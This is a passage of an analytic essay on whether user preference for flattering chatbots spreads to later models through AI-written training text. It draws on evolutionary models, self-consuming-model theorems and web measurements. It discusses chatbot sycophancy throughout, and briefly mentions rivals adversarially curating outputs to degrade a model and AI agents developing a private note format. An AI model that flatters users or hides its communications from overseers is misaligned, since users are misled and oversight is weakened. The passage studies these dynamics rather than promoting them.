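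Suppose that one chatbot praises 60 percent of the mediocre poems users show it and another praises 40 percent, for an average of 50 percent. The first writes three quarters of the AI text that reaches later training, and the second writes the rest. Weighted by their shares of that text, the average is 55 percent. The selection term is the difference between the two averages, 5 points, which biologists call the selection differential. Suppose also that both successors praise 50.1 percent of such poems because they learned mostly from human writing. The average has risen by only 0.1 points, so the transmission term must be −4.9 points. In the equation, corpus stabilization is therefore a transmission term that cancels most of the selection term.

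The other term can also outweigh selection when the two act in opposite directions. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five members of the previous generation. In one version, intricate songs brought prestige and attracted more pupils. But pupils forgot some of the surprising turns and filled in obvious ones, so the songs became steadily simpler even though selection favoured intricacy. Chatbots could likewise become blunter in a market that rewards flattery, if models trained on flattering text consistently produced less flattery than that text contained.

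Nettle thinks transmission may account for most change in human culture. In some experiments, each person passes a story or an invented language to exactly one other person. No version can have more descendants than another, so there is no selection, yet grammatical regularities and familiar musical rhythms emerge quite quickly. Cells, however, copy DNA without regard to its content, so the transmission term is usually close to zero. Biologists can therefore usually attribute a steady improvement in design to selection, but nobody can safely make the same inference about songs or chatbots.

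Gardner shows that the selection term in the equation equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against it. If pupils copy the average of their teachers, the pupils' overall average is the same whether each has one teacher or five, because popular teachers are equally overrepresented in both cases. Having more teachers therefore doesn't weaken selection in the first generation.

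The difference appears in the second generation. Pupils who average five independently chosen teachers have only about a fifth of their teachers' variance, so selection has less variation to act on in each generation. If the slope stays the same, a first change of 5 points is followed by changes of 1 point and then 0.2, and the total never goes much above 6. The effect is extreme for models trained on the same web text, since they share nearly all of their teachers.

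However, models usually come to differ again because companies post-train them on different examples and for different customers. Users therefore have a choice in each generation of chatbots, which restores the selection term but leaves the transmission term unchanged. As a result, one model can win the market in each generation without much of its character reaching the next generation through the corpus.

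The equation may also not apply at all, because using it requires knowing which parents contributed to which offspring, and a pretraining corpus has millions of authors. Nettle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that with too many parents there are no parents. This problem is less serious for a few very large chatbots than for individual human writers, because one could at least estimate how much text each chatbot contributes. But quantity of text is a poor measure of fitness if some kinds of text influence a trait much more than others, as they did in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

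### When weak selection beats strong attraction

Henrich and Boyd (2002) gave the best-known reply to Sperber in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*. They accepted, for the sake of argument, that people reconstruct ideas inaccurately and that attractors are strong, then built three mathematical models to show that selection can still matter.

Model 1 represents beliefs, such as what people think the Moon is, as values from 0 to 1. Someone at 0 believes the Moon is a conscious being with moods and goals, and someone at 1 believes it is just a rock. Someone in between might think that the Moon's emotions cause 23 percent of its colour and the physics of light causes the rest. Such mixtures are hard to reason with, so learners tend to simplify them.

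Each learner observes one other person and tries to infer that person's belief. If the true value is below 0.6, the learner infers a value half as far from 0, and if it is above 0.6, a value half as far from 1. The strength of attraction is therefore 0.5. Selection is much weaker, at 0.05, meaning that people who think the Moon is a rock are 5 percent more likely to serve as examples than people who think it is conscious, perhaps because they are more successful.

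Henrich and Boyd started with 200 people spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 60 percent were on the conscious-Moon side. Attraction quickly moved almost everyone to one end or the other. After that, a learner who observed someone at an attractor ended up there too, so only chance and the 5 percent advantage affected the balance between the two beliefs. The odds in favour of the rock belief grow by 5 percent each round, so that belief takes a little over fifty rounds to go from 40 to 90 percent of the population. It wins even though selection is ten times weaker than attraction and more people started nearer the other end.

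Attraction thus helped selection by making inheritance accurate. A learner who saw a muddled belief turned it into one of two clear ones, which later learners copied without further change. Henrich and Boyd found that the stronger the attractors are relative to selection, the more the population behaves as if it had two discrete variants, like two versions of a gene.

Claidière and Sperber (2007) replied in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution* that this result depends on treating attraction as deterministic. In Model 1, nobody who observes a rock believer adopts the belief that the Moon is conscious. Sperber had described attraction as probabilistic, and Claidière and Sperber argue that attraction and selection then both affect the final outcome. Suppose that 10 percent of learners who observe a rock believer adopt the conscious-Moon belief, and 2 percent make the opposite change.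 Without selection, the rock belief would settle at 17 percent of the population. With the same 5 percent advantage as before, it would settle at 23 percent, so selection makes it more common but does not make it the majority belief.

Model 1 is also a poor match for pretraining because every learner in it starts from an example that selection has already affected, so small advantages build up each round. A pretraining corpus includes unselected human text in every generation. If nine in ten of Henrich and Boyd's learners had taken their example from the original population each time, the rock belief would have stayed close to 40 percent indefinitely. So Model 1 doesn't refute the argument from the corpus. It is a much better match for a developer who trains a new model on the answers of one successful chatbot, because that model starts from a selected example.

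### Do language models follow the majority?

Henrich and Boyd's Model 2 addresses a different objection, that people misread one another too often for traditions to last. In the model, each person holds belief A or B, and a learner misreads any given person 20 percent of the time. If everyone starts with A and each learner copies one person, the share holding A falls to 80 percent, then 68, then 61, and approaches one half, so no tradition could last.

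Now suppose each learner observes ten people, with a 20 percent chance of misreading each one, and adopts whichever belief seems more common. If everyone holds A, a learner will usually misread about two of the ten, which still leaves a clear majority for A. The learner can adopt the wrong belief only if it misreads at least five people. If a coin toss settles ties, about 2 percent of learners will adopt the wrong belief.

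Majority-following preserves traditions but also makes them hard to displace. Under the same assumptions, a rare belief whose holders are 5 percent more likely to serve as examples stays at about 3 percent of the population. Henrich and Boyd show that a belief can spread when its holders are twice as successful as everyone else. They think cultural selection is often strong enough for this, noting that innovations typically spread over decades, whereas genetic change can take millennia.

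If language models simply followed the majority of their training text, corpus stabilization would be very strong. Suppose most reviews in the corpus are candid and a flattering chatbot adds some gushing ones. A model that followed the majority would not be affected by the gushing reviews until they nearly outnumbered the candid ones.

But training a model to predict the next word recovers the frequencies in the text, provided the model can represent them, as Riis (2026) proves in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*. If 30 percent of reviews open with praise, a well-trained model gives praise a probability of about 30 percent. When AI text raises the figure to 31 percent, the model's probability rises to about 31 percent. Even a small minority has an effect, so human text can dilute the influence of a successful chatbot but can't block it.

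If Henrich and Boyd's learners had matched proportions, as language models do, learning from ten sources would not have helped them either. When everyone in a population holds A and learners misread a fifth of the examples they see, learners who reproduce the proportions they think they saw will reduce A to 80 percent, whether each observes ten people or ten million. The majority rule corrects these errors, and having more sources helps only when learners use that rule. Language models need this correction less than people do, because they learn to reproduce the text itself and don't have to guess at a belief behind it.

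Something like majority-following can also arise after training, when a model generates text. Riis compares two ways of producing text from the same trained model. If the model samples from its probabilities, 30 percent of its reviews open with praise, but if it always chooses the most probable opening, none do. With the second method, raising the share of praise in the training text from 49 to 51 percent takes the model from never opening with praise to always doing so. Competition could then add flattering text for years without visibly changing the model's behaviour, until a small further addition changed it completely.

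Real chatbots probably fall somewhere between these cases. For example, Liu and colleagues' political models sometimes exaggerated the lean of their training data. Such exaggeration would protect a candid majority for a while, then speed up its decline once flattery became the more common response.

In Model 3, every learner tries to copy a skill, such as making arrows, from the best practitioner, and usually ends up less skilled. The average skill can still rise if there are enough learners and their mistakes vary enough, because a mistake occasionally improves on the original.

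### Does averaging dilute a rare trait?

The idea that many parents weaken selection is older than genetics. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that a rare favourable variant would disappear through interbreeding. Like most people at the time, he assumed that offspring were a blend of their parents. An animal with an unusual advantage would almost certainly mate with an ordinary one, and its young would have half the advantage. Their young would have a quarter, and after ten such matings less than a thousandth would remain, so selection would have no time to act.

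Mendel's discoveries answered Jenkin's objection for living things, because a gene passes on whole or not at all. But training a model on the pooled output of several others is a form of blending. If one chatbot in ten has an unusual habit and a successor is trained equally on all ten, the habit appears in the successor's training data at a tenth of its original frequency. Gilestro therefore treats blending as the baseline for judging any method of combining models.

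In the baseline, Gilestro compares a child model that learns from one randomly chosen parent with a child that learns from the average of N parents. A rare item, such as a fact or a mode of behaviour, has the same expected share in both children's training samples. Its chance of surviving into the child is also practically the same if it is so rare that even a parent that has it would seldom contribute more than one copy. Averaging makes the item N times as likely to be in the mixture but only 1/N as common when it is there, so the two effects cancel.

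For example, suppose that one of ten parents has a habit that appears in one of every thousand texts it writes, and that each child learns from 100 texts. A child that learns from one random parent has a 10 percent chance of getting the parent with the habit, and then about a 10 percent chance of seeing the habit, so its overall chance is about 1 percent. If a child learns equally from all ten parents, the habit appears in only one of every ten thousand texts, so the child's chance of seeing it is again about 1 percent.

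More common habits are more likely to survive averaging than learning from a single random parent. If the habit appears in one in twenty of that parent's texts, it survives about 10 percent of the time with a single random parent and 39 percent of the time with the average of all ten. Learning from many models at once therefore doesn't make a trait more likely to vanish than learning from one at random. It does reduce the differences between successors, as the Price equation showed, and prevents any of them from inheriting the trait at full strength.

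Developers don't have to take a plain average, however. Gilestro also considers a "union", which keeps each item at the strength it has in the parent that shows it most strongly. Under this rule, every additional parent makes a rare item more likely to survive. The rule requires a way to tell which parent to trust on each item. Filtering AI text for the answers that users liked best would work similarly, and could spread a rare flattering manner even if most of the source models lacked it.

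In a related test, Gilestro compared two ways of combining language models that each specialised in one kind of task. On deliberately hard tasks, averaging their weights produced a model that got 41 percent of answers right, no better than the best single specialist. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one gave 50 percent. This suggests that blending can dilute abilities in practice as well as in theory. But averaging weights is different from averaging text, and the experiment measured skills, so it is weak evidence about values.

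As Gilestro notes, later work also showed that Jenkin's arithmetic fails even under blending if the favourable variant keeps arising afresh. Flattery in chatbots does keep arising, because user ratings can reward it in the post-training of every new model, including models that inherited none of it from their predecessors. Diluting flattery in the corpus therefore can't eliminate it while ratings keep rewarding it.

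### Could selection choose between assistant characters?

Model 1 becomes more relevant to AI if its attractors are characters. The persona selection model holds that post-training picks out an assistant from the many characters a model learned to imitate in pretraining. Suppose that human writing makes two of these characters especially easy to adopt, a warm helper who praises everything and a candid expert, and that mixtures of the two are hard to maintain. Training on that writing would then pull each new model strongly towards one or the other without determining which.

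A modest amount of post-training might then decide which character a model plays, and developers choose their post-training data partly by looking at which chatbots people use. If the flatterer became popular, competitors could steer their next models towards it. People have already written everything a model needs to play that character, so selection would only have to pass on the choice of character, and hardly any of the flatterer's own text would need to enter the corpus.

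This is a serious problem for step 4. Human text would stabilise the details of each character but would not limit market selection between them. Adding more human text of the same kind would not help, because it would strengthen both attractors equally.

It isn't clear that assistants have attractors of this kind, though. The trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues gives the idea some support, since a few examples were enough to make the model abandon its charter. But the same model still endorsed the charter in ordinary chat, which is odd if it had taken on a different character. Liu and colleagues' models could also settle in the political middle, so intermediate positions can apparently be stable. If intermediate degrees of flattery are stable too, there are no separate characters to select between, and selection's effect through the corpus depends on how much selected text the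 next model learns from.

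## How far can selection move later models at a given share of AI text?

Step 3 of the argument from the corpus holds that one deployed model's success changes only a small part of the corpus. How well this protects later models depends on how much of the text AI writes. A simple calculation can illustrate the sizes involved, but it is not a forecast. It ignores post-training, treats all text as equally influential, and holds the AI share, human writing and users' tastes constant across generations.

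### Traits that come in degrees

Measure flattery by the percentage of mediocre poems that a chatbot praises. Let d be the distance, in percentage points, between the average chatbot and the average human writer, and let a be the AI share of the corpus. Users prefer the more flattering chatbots, so the AI text that reaches the next corpus exceeds the average chatbot by the selection differential, S. It therefore lies d + S above the human average. The rest of the corpus is human text, which lies at the human average by definition. If a new model reproduces the average of everything it reads, then

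new d = a(d + S)

Suppose that chatbots start out exactly as flattering as people. The first round of selection moves the next generation by aS. Only a fraction a of that shift survives into the generation after, but selection adds another aS. Every push fades in this way, so after many generations the total is S(a + a² + a³ + …), which comes to

d = aS / (1 − a)

| AI share (a) | Shift after one generation | Eventual shift | Generations to reach half of it | Generations to reach 90% of it |
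|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10S | 0.11S | 1 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0.35S | 0.54S | 1 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.50S | S | 1 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.90S | 9S | 7 | 22 |
| 1 | S | no limit | – | – |

In the earlier example of two chatbots that praised 60 and 40 percent of mediocre poems, S was 5 points. If models wrote 10 percent of the corpus, selection of that strength would raise the average praise rate by a total of about half a point, however long the competition continued. The total rise would be 5 points if models wrote 50 percent of the corpus, and 45 points if they wrote 90 percent.

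Most of the increase in the eventual shift comes at high shares of AI text. Going from 10 to 50 percent adds 0.89S, while going from 50 to 90 percent adds 8S. Larger shifts also take longer. At 90 percent, half of the shift takes about seven generations, or two to seven years if a generation lasts between three months and a year, and a measurement of flattery after one generation would show only a tenth of the eventual change. If the AI text came from many past generations and not just the latest one, the eventual shift would be the same size but take longer to reach.

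Human text limits learner bias much less than it limits selection. If every new model is b points more flattering than the text it learned from, the eventual shift is b/(1 − a), where a is the AI share of the text. At an AI share of 10 percent, the shift is about 1.1b, ten times the effect of a selection differential of the same size. The difference arises because the bias applies in full to each new model, while selection affects a new model only through the AI part of its corpus.

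The formula also assumes that models match their training text. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyses models that learn partly from their own labels, and derives that such loops are more stable when a model's outputs stay close to the frequencies in its data and when humans supply more of the labels. Departures from the first condition matter more when the AI share is high. If models exaggerate every departure from the human average by a fifth, the eventual shift at an AI share of 10 percent rises only from 0.11S to 0.14S. At 90 percent the shift has no limit, because each generation multiplies the existing distance from the human average by 1.08.

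### Traits that human writing lacks

People already flatter one another, so selection on flattery only has to change the amount. Some other habits hardly exist in human text and are either present in an answer or absent. Suppose one chatbot opens every answer by rating the user's question out of ten, and users enjoy this. Could the habit spread to later models through the training corpus?

Human text corresponds to the migrants in a model from biology. In this model, a gene variant helps animals on an island, but migrants keep arriving from a continent where no animal has it. As *Evolution of polygenic traits under global vs local adaptation* recounts, the island loses the variant if migration is too strong relative to selection.

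Let p be the share of chatbots' answers that have the habit, and suppose that text with the habit reaches the next corpus 1 + s times as often as text without it. While the habit is rare,

new p = a(1 + s)p

The habit spreads if a(1 + s) is greater than 1. If it is less than 1, the habit gets rarer every generation until it is gone. In terms of the human share, 1 − a, it persists only if

1 − a < s / (1 + s)

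This is a simple case of a condition that Bürger (2013) gives in *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics*. If text with the habit has a 10 percent advantage over other AI text in reaching the corpus (s = 0.1), the habit persists only if humans write less than 9 percent of the corpus. If it reaches the corpus twice as often (s = 1), humans must write less than half. At an AI share of 10 percent, the habit dies out unless its text reaches the corpus more than ten times as often as other AI text. At 35 percent, the threshold is nearly three times as often.

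The habit becomes common fairly quickly as the human share of the corpus falls below the threshold. With s = 1, it settles at 2 percent of answers when humans write 49 percent of the corpus, 20 percent when they write 40 percent, and 50 percent when they write 25 percent.

Human text weakens selection on flattery smoothly but stops the rating habit altogether, because selection adds to flattery but multiplies the rating habit. Companies keep releasing chatbots that differ in how much they flatter, so selection adds some flattery every generation, even when the average chatbot is no more flattering than people are. Human text pulls the average back in proportion to how far it has already moved, so there is no pull at the start and some shift always remains. The rating habit can grow only from what is already there, so if human text dilutes it faster than selection multiplies it, the habit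 shrinks every generation.

The threshold therefore disappears once something keeps supplying the habit. If post-training puts the rating into 1 percent of answers in every generation, then with s = 1 and an AI share of 10 percent, the habit persists at about 1.25 percent, so corpus selection adds little to what developers are already doing.

Both patterns have counterparts among animals. *Immigration counter-acts local micro-evolution of a major fitness component* describes how immigrants held back the evolution of a trait that varies by degree in wild song sparrows. In the simulations of *Migration Thresholds Govern Allele Collapse Under Repeated Gene Flooding*, local gene variants usually survived when migrants made up less than 10 to 15 percent of the breeding population, but were nearly certain to be lost above 15 to 20 percent. Those percentages apply only to the simulated population,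 but the island model also predicts a sudden loss.

Two complications from biology could matter for chatbots. The first is that selection may act on many traits together. *Reproductive isolation via polygenic local adaptation in sub-divided populations* compares islands where selection acts on few genes with islands where it acts on many. With few genes, the local variants decline fairly smoothly as migration rises. With many, they persist much better, because selection removes the newcomers' genes as a set before they can mix in, but they collapse once migration passes a critical rate. If users accept or reject an answer's manner as a whole, the many small habits that make it up might survive together at a share of human text that would eliminate each one separately.

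The other is that some habits are useful only when they are common. A private format for notes between AI agents is useless until other agents can read it. Bürger analyzes a similar case in genetics, where a variant gives almost no benefit to animals with a single copy. For one set of parameter values, when migrants parent between about 1 and 5 percent of the young, the variant dies out if it starts rare and survives if it starts common. Similarly, a habit like the note format could persist only because one company had dominated the market for a while.

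### Effective AI share

Everything so far has counted words, although some text influences a trait far more than its length suggests. If each word of AI text has w times as much influence on a trait as a word of human text, the effective AI share is

wa / (wa + 1 − a)

| AI share by word count | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 53% |
| 35% | 5% | 35% | 84% |
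| 50% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 47% | 90% | 99% |

With an AI share of 10 percent and w = 10, the corpus acts as though models had written 53 percent of it. Using this effective share in the formula for flattery makes the eventual shift exactly w times as large, raising it from 0.11S to 1.1S. The advantage the rating habit needs to persist falls from tenfold to 1.9-fold.

There is some reason to expect w to be well above 1 for traits of AI assistants. Matching the effect that Tice and colleagues got by adding about 1 percent of text about well-behaved AIs would require a w of around 400. That is surely far too high for ordinary AI text, which is rarely so directly about the trait.

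The value of w also depends on the trait. AI-written product descriptions could strongly influence how a model describes shoes but hardly affect whether it admits mistakes. w can also be less than 1, for instance if AI text is so repetitive that developers discard most of it as near-duplicates. Determining w would require experiments that train models on different mixtures and compare the results, because counting AI pages doesn't measure their influence.

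### Where the selection differential comes from

The formulas treat S as a fixed number. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) instead derives the change from a description of how users choose. A model produces K options, a user picks one, and only that one enters the next training set. The image generator Midjourney works roughly like this. It offers four pictures, users enlarge the one they like, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged ones.

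Ferbach and colleagues give each option a reward r, which measures how much users like it, and assume that users pick it with probability proportional to e^r. An option with one more point of reward than another in the same set is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. They also assume that every new model reproduces its training set exactly.

When the training set contains no human data, they prove that the average of e^r rises in every generation by at least

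((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

where Var(e^r) is the variance of e^r among the model's outputs and r* is the highest reward available. More varied outputs give selection more to work with. But selection uses that variety up, and the process ends when every output has the maximum reward. The researchers tried this with a model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of object, and kept the pictures that a classifier rated most likely to be aeroplanes. Within ten rounds the model was producing almost nothing else. So in the row of the first table with no limit, the real limit is the point at which all the outputs are equally popular.

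A constant S is also doubtful because, by the Price equation, selection weakens when deployed models are alike. But selection can also act on the separate answers of a single model, as in Ferbach and colleagues' proof, as long as people publish the answers they like and delete the rest.

### What human data changes

Ferbach and colleagues then mix human data back in at every round. The average reward still ends up higher than in the human data, so selection still has an effect. But they prove that the model can't move arbitrarily far from the human data if the AI share of the training data is below 1/K, where K is the number of options users choose from. That threshold is 25 percent with four options and 50 percent with two.

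The island model gives the same number. A user who keeps one of K options can make an output at most K times as common as it was, so 1 + s is at most K. A habit that human text lacks persists only if a(1 + s) is greater than 1, where a is the AI share. When a is below 1/K, no such habit can persist, however strongly users prefer it.

By the same reasoning, no type of output can become more than (1 − a)/(1 − aK) times as common as it is in human data. With an AI share of 10 percent (a = 0.1) and four options (K = 4), the limit is 1.5 times. This is a worst case, and for common traits the real change is much smaller. Suppose that half of human reviews flatter the author, and that users always pick a flattering reply when at least one of the four offered is flattering. The limit would allow flattery to reach 75 percent, but it settles just under 55 percent.

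At an AI share of 50 percent, the same users would raise flattery to about 75 percent of replies. The simple formula gives 94 percent when S is held at its starting value of 44 points. But S falls to 25 points by the time three quarters of replies are flattering, because few candid replies are left to select against. A constant S therefore overstates the eventual shift in traits that are already common, especially at high AI shares.

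In a test with one third AI data, Ferbach and colleagues kept the pictures that a classifier was most confident about. The ten kinds of picture stayed about equally common, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. When they trained on AI data alone, some kinds crowded out others because the classifier happened to be more confident about them, although the reward didn't explicitly favour any kind. Selection for one trait can thus change others, and human data limited that effect as well.

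### Users who disagree, and users who cheat

In Ferbach and colleagues' proofs, all users share one set of preferences. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, let users have different tastes and choose inconsistently. The threshold of 1/K still holds. Below it, they prove that the models settle at the same endpoint from any starting point. With four options and an AI share of 10 percent, the distance to that endpoint shrinks by at least 60 percent per generation. Above the threshold, they neither prove nor disprove that the models settle.

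The paper also examines the limiting case where users choose from an unlimited number of options. If the best-liked kind of output already occurs in the human data, any positive human share lets the process settle, under some technical conditions. This fits the contrast between flattery and the rating habit, because the island model has a threshold only for traits that human text lacks.

Without human data, the process still settles, but a tiny change in preferences can completely change where it ends up. If candid and flattering answers are almost equally popular, the slightly more popular kind eventually takes over, so a small shift in preferences can reverse the result. Human data removes this sensitivity in the cases where the process has been proved to settle.

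Disagreement among users can also preserve variety without any human data. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with two groups of users whose tastes conflict. If each group strongly prefers its own favourites, and outputs that neither group favours become steadily rarer, the model ends up producing a mixture roughly proportional to how often each group chooses. If 70 percent of choices came from people who want praise and 30 percent from people who want criticism, around 30 percent of answers would stay critical. Collapse onto a single type of output therefore depends on a shared preference as well as on the absence of human data. Users' tastes in flattery probably differ enough for this to matter, but the more that people who want criticism also enjoy praise, the further the mixture can move from the 70–30 split.

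Some users may be dishonest. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad answers on a rival's platform, so that the rival's next model learns from them. The model still improves by the standards of real users if the hostile choices have positive covariance with genuine preferences, meaning that the two tend to favour the same outputs. Improvement is no longer guaranteed if they conflict.

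Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data isn't a sufficient defence, and they are right that the model may still end up worse than the real data it started from. But they prove a lower limit on quality, and that limit is higher when the share of real data is higher. In the formula for flattery, too, a higher share of real data reduces the effect of selection. Hostile users can make S negative, but the eventual shift is still aS/(1 − a), so at an AI share of 10 percent it is one ninth of S, whoever does the selecting.

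Companies can also interfere with one another unintentionally. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two models that train on their own and each other's outputs. The models stabilise if both get enough real data. But when one company relies more on its users' choices, its model can end up serving those users worse, because the change also affects the other model, whose outputs the first model trains on. So a company that selects for candour can't assume its next model will be more candid if that model also learns from a rival's text.

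### If human writing moves too

All of these results treat human data as fixed, but it may change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that help from language models changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write, and that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions. If people who use flattering chatbots begin to write more flatteringly, human text will still pull new models back, but towards a more flattering style than before.

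If recent human writing eventually shifts as far as the chatbots do while older writing doesn't change, the eventual shift is aS divided by the share of the corpus that never changes. At an AI share of 10 percent, with the human text split equally between old and recent, this gives 0.22S, twice the shift when all human text stays fixed. In this case, only the older part of the human text limits the shift.

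If all the human text in the corpus moved toward AI text, there would be no limit on the change, but it could be very slow. If human writers closed a tenth of the gap between themselves and chatbots in each generation, then at an AI share of 10 percent, both would move in the same direction by about 0.01S per generation. Moving by S would take a hundred generations, or 25 to 100 years. At an AI share of 50 percent, it would take twelve generations.

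Both writing and users' tastes can change. In the mathematical model of Wei and colleagues, users gradually come to like whatever the AI produces. Without real data, this locks in small early advantages. In one experiment that began with users who liked aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes among the generated pictures rose from about 10 to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When the users initially liked cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90 percent of the training pictures were real, all ten kinds stayed about equally common from either starting point.

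They also prove that there is a single endpoint if the AI share is small enough, but the proof is extremely conservative. With choices as sharp as those in the experiments, the share would have to be no more than about one part in ten billion. The experiments therefore support 10 percent as a safe share much better than the theorem does, though they cover only 20 rounds with small pictures and one shorter list of news topics. Nobody has shown the same for a chatbot's manner.

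### If developers filter

Developers can filter the text they collect before training on it. Removing nine tenths of the AI text and no human text has the same effect as setting w to 0.1. At an AI share of 90 percent, this would cut the eventual shift from 9S to 0.9S, so even an imperfect filter helps a lot when models write most of the raw text.

This assumes that the filter removes AI text at random. But a detector is more likely to miss the AI text that sounds most human, and a quality filter keeps the text that its designers or their scoring model rate highest. If the scoring model rates flattering prose highly, filtering lowers the amount of AI text but raises S. It could also favour the more flattering human writers, so that the human part of the corpus would no longer match the human average.

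*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the developer and the public want different things from a model. The developer selects outputs for training, the public decides which of the new model's outputs survive online, and the original human data shrinks to a negligible share. If some outputs are the favourites of both, only those remain in the end. If there are none, the paper concludes that the developer's favourites survive and the public chooses among them. For example, if the developer insisted on honesty and the public preferred flattery, the most flattering of the honest answers would remain.

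That last result seems to depend on the developer's filter being nearly absolute. Under the paper's selection rule, each side only makes the outputs it prefers more likely. These effects multiply over repeated rounds, so the output with the highest combined reward would probably win, even if it is neither side's first choice. For example, if the developer mildly prefers honesty and the public strongly prefers praise, outputs that praise the user could win over honest ones.

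Developers can also choose which human data to keep. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four kinds of picture, out of ten, to make up at least 8 percent of the output, although users initially preferred aeroplanes. With half the training set real and equal numbers of real pictures of each kind, all four fell short after 20 rounds. All four passed the target with only a third of the set real when the researchers chose real pictures that favoured those kinds. If this carries over to text, a modest amount of well-chosen human writing, such as candid reviews by knowledgeable people, could preserve a trait better than a larger amount of ordinary web text.

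## How much of the training data is now written by AI?

Published estimates of how much text AI writes range from about 10 to 50 percent. In the simple formula for flattery, the eventual shift is nine times as large at the top of that range as at the bottom. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, and four shares in particular are easy to confuse:

- The AI share of new pages. In English, this is probably between a third and a half.
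- The AI share of all pages in a current crawl of the web, including old ones. Estimates for English run from 10 to 33 percent.
- The AI share of the text that remains after a developer has filtered its crawls. There seem to be no published figures.
- The AI share of the final training mix, which also includes text that the developer had models write. Where developers give enough detail, this is about 30 percent or more.

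The formulas need the share of the final mix, but outside researchers can usually measure only web pages.

### New pages

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on a sample of web pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They tested the longest paragraph from the oldest saved copy of each page, excluding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or wasn't in English. Pangram detected almost no AI text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but by mid-2025 it classified about 35 percent of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

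*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, reports a higher figure: AI has written close to 50 percent of new articles since early 2025, up from 36 percent a year after ChatGPT's release. Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. It counted an article as AI-written if most of its text appeared to be, and averaged the results of three detectors. Companies mass-produce articles and listicles to attract visitors from search engines, so AI probably writes a larger share of them than of new web pages in general. Graphite suspects that the share stopped growing because publishers found that AI articles do poorly in search.

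AI text had also reached more carefully edited sites by 2024. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set two detectors to flag only 1 percent of older articles. The detectors then flagged over 5 percent of new English articles, and the flagged articles were often self-promotional.

The tone of this text matters as well as its quantity. Dolezal and colleagues scored pages for positive sentiment, and AI pages averaged 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the rest. AI pages were also about a third more similar to one another in meaning. Some of the difference in sentiment may reflect what people use AI to write, since advertisements are more cheerful than complaints whoever writes them. Even so, AI text on the web already seems to differ from human text in a trait close to flattery, whereas the earlier calculation assumed that chatbots started at the human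 average.

### All the pages in a crawl

A developer that downloads today's web also gets pages that people wrote in 2010. For the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) therefore sampled pages of every age. They drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, dated January 2021 to July 2026, and checked them with a free version of the AI detector Pangram. About 10 percent of the July 2026 sample showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Across the 2026 samples, the rate was around 9 percent on .com sites and about 1 percent on .edu and .gov sites.

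Pew Research Center's figure for pages dated after ChatGPT's release was 35 percent, which agrees with the Internet Archive result. But Pew could find dates for only 10 to 15 percent of pages, and those pages aren't a random subset. If both of Pew's figures held for English pages in general, only about three in ten pages would be newer than ChatGPT.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied the same archive on a much larger scale, with 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots. It estimates that 24 percent of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The estimate was 33 percent for English-only pages and 17 percent for pages with no English.

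| Study | Pages | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles, early 2026 | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
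| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in any language, August 2026 | 24% |

Graphite found a level trend, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024 to 8.1 since January 2025. Both can be true. If AI kept writing half of all new pages, its share of all pages would keep rising towards a half as new pages replaced old ones. But that rise would normally slow over time, so something else must be causing the acceleration. AI's share may still be growing among pages that aren't articles, or site owners may be rewriting old pages with AI. About four fifths of the increase came from the least-linked 99 percent of domains, which include a Louisville dog-walking service and a German hair salon. Such businesses probably publish few articles that meet Graphite's criteria.

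### Why two teams got 10 and 33 percent

The large gap between two teams' figures for English pages is harder to explain, because both used the same archive, a month apart, and the same free version of Pangram. That detector is a language model trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. It gives each text a score, and researchers have to decide how high a score counts as AI writing.

Bestvater and colleagues chose a threshold that made the free version agree closely with Pangram's commercial one. At that threshold, the free version flagged only about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably by mistake. Visokay and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1 percent of human texts in a benchmark, but on real pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. Their threshold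 evidently flagged pages much more readily than Bestvater and colleagues' did. The errors clustered within sites, probably because page templates set off the detector, and Visokay and colleagues corrected for them afterwards.

For a single detector, the correction works like this:

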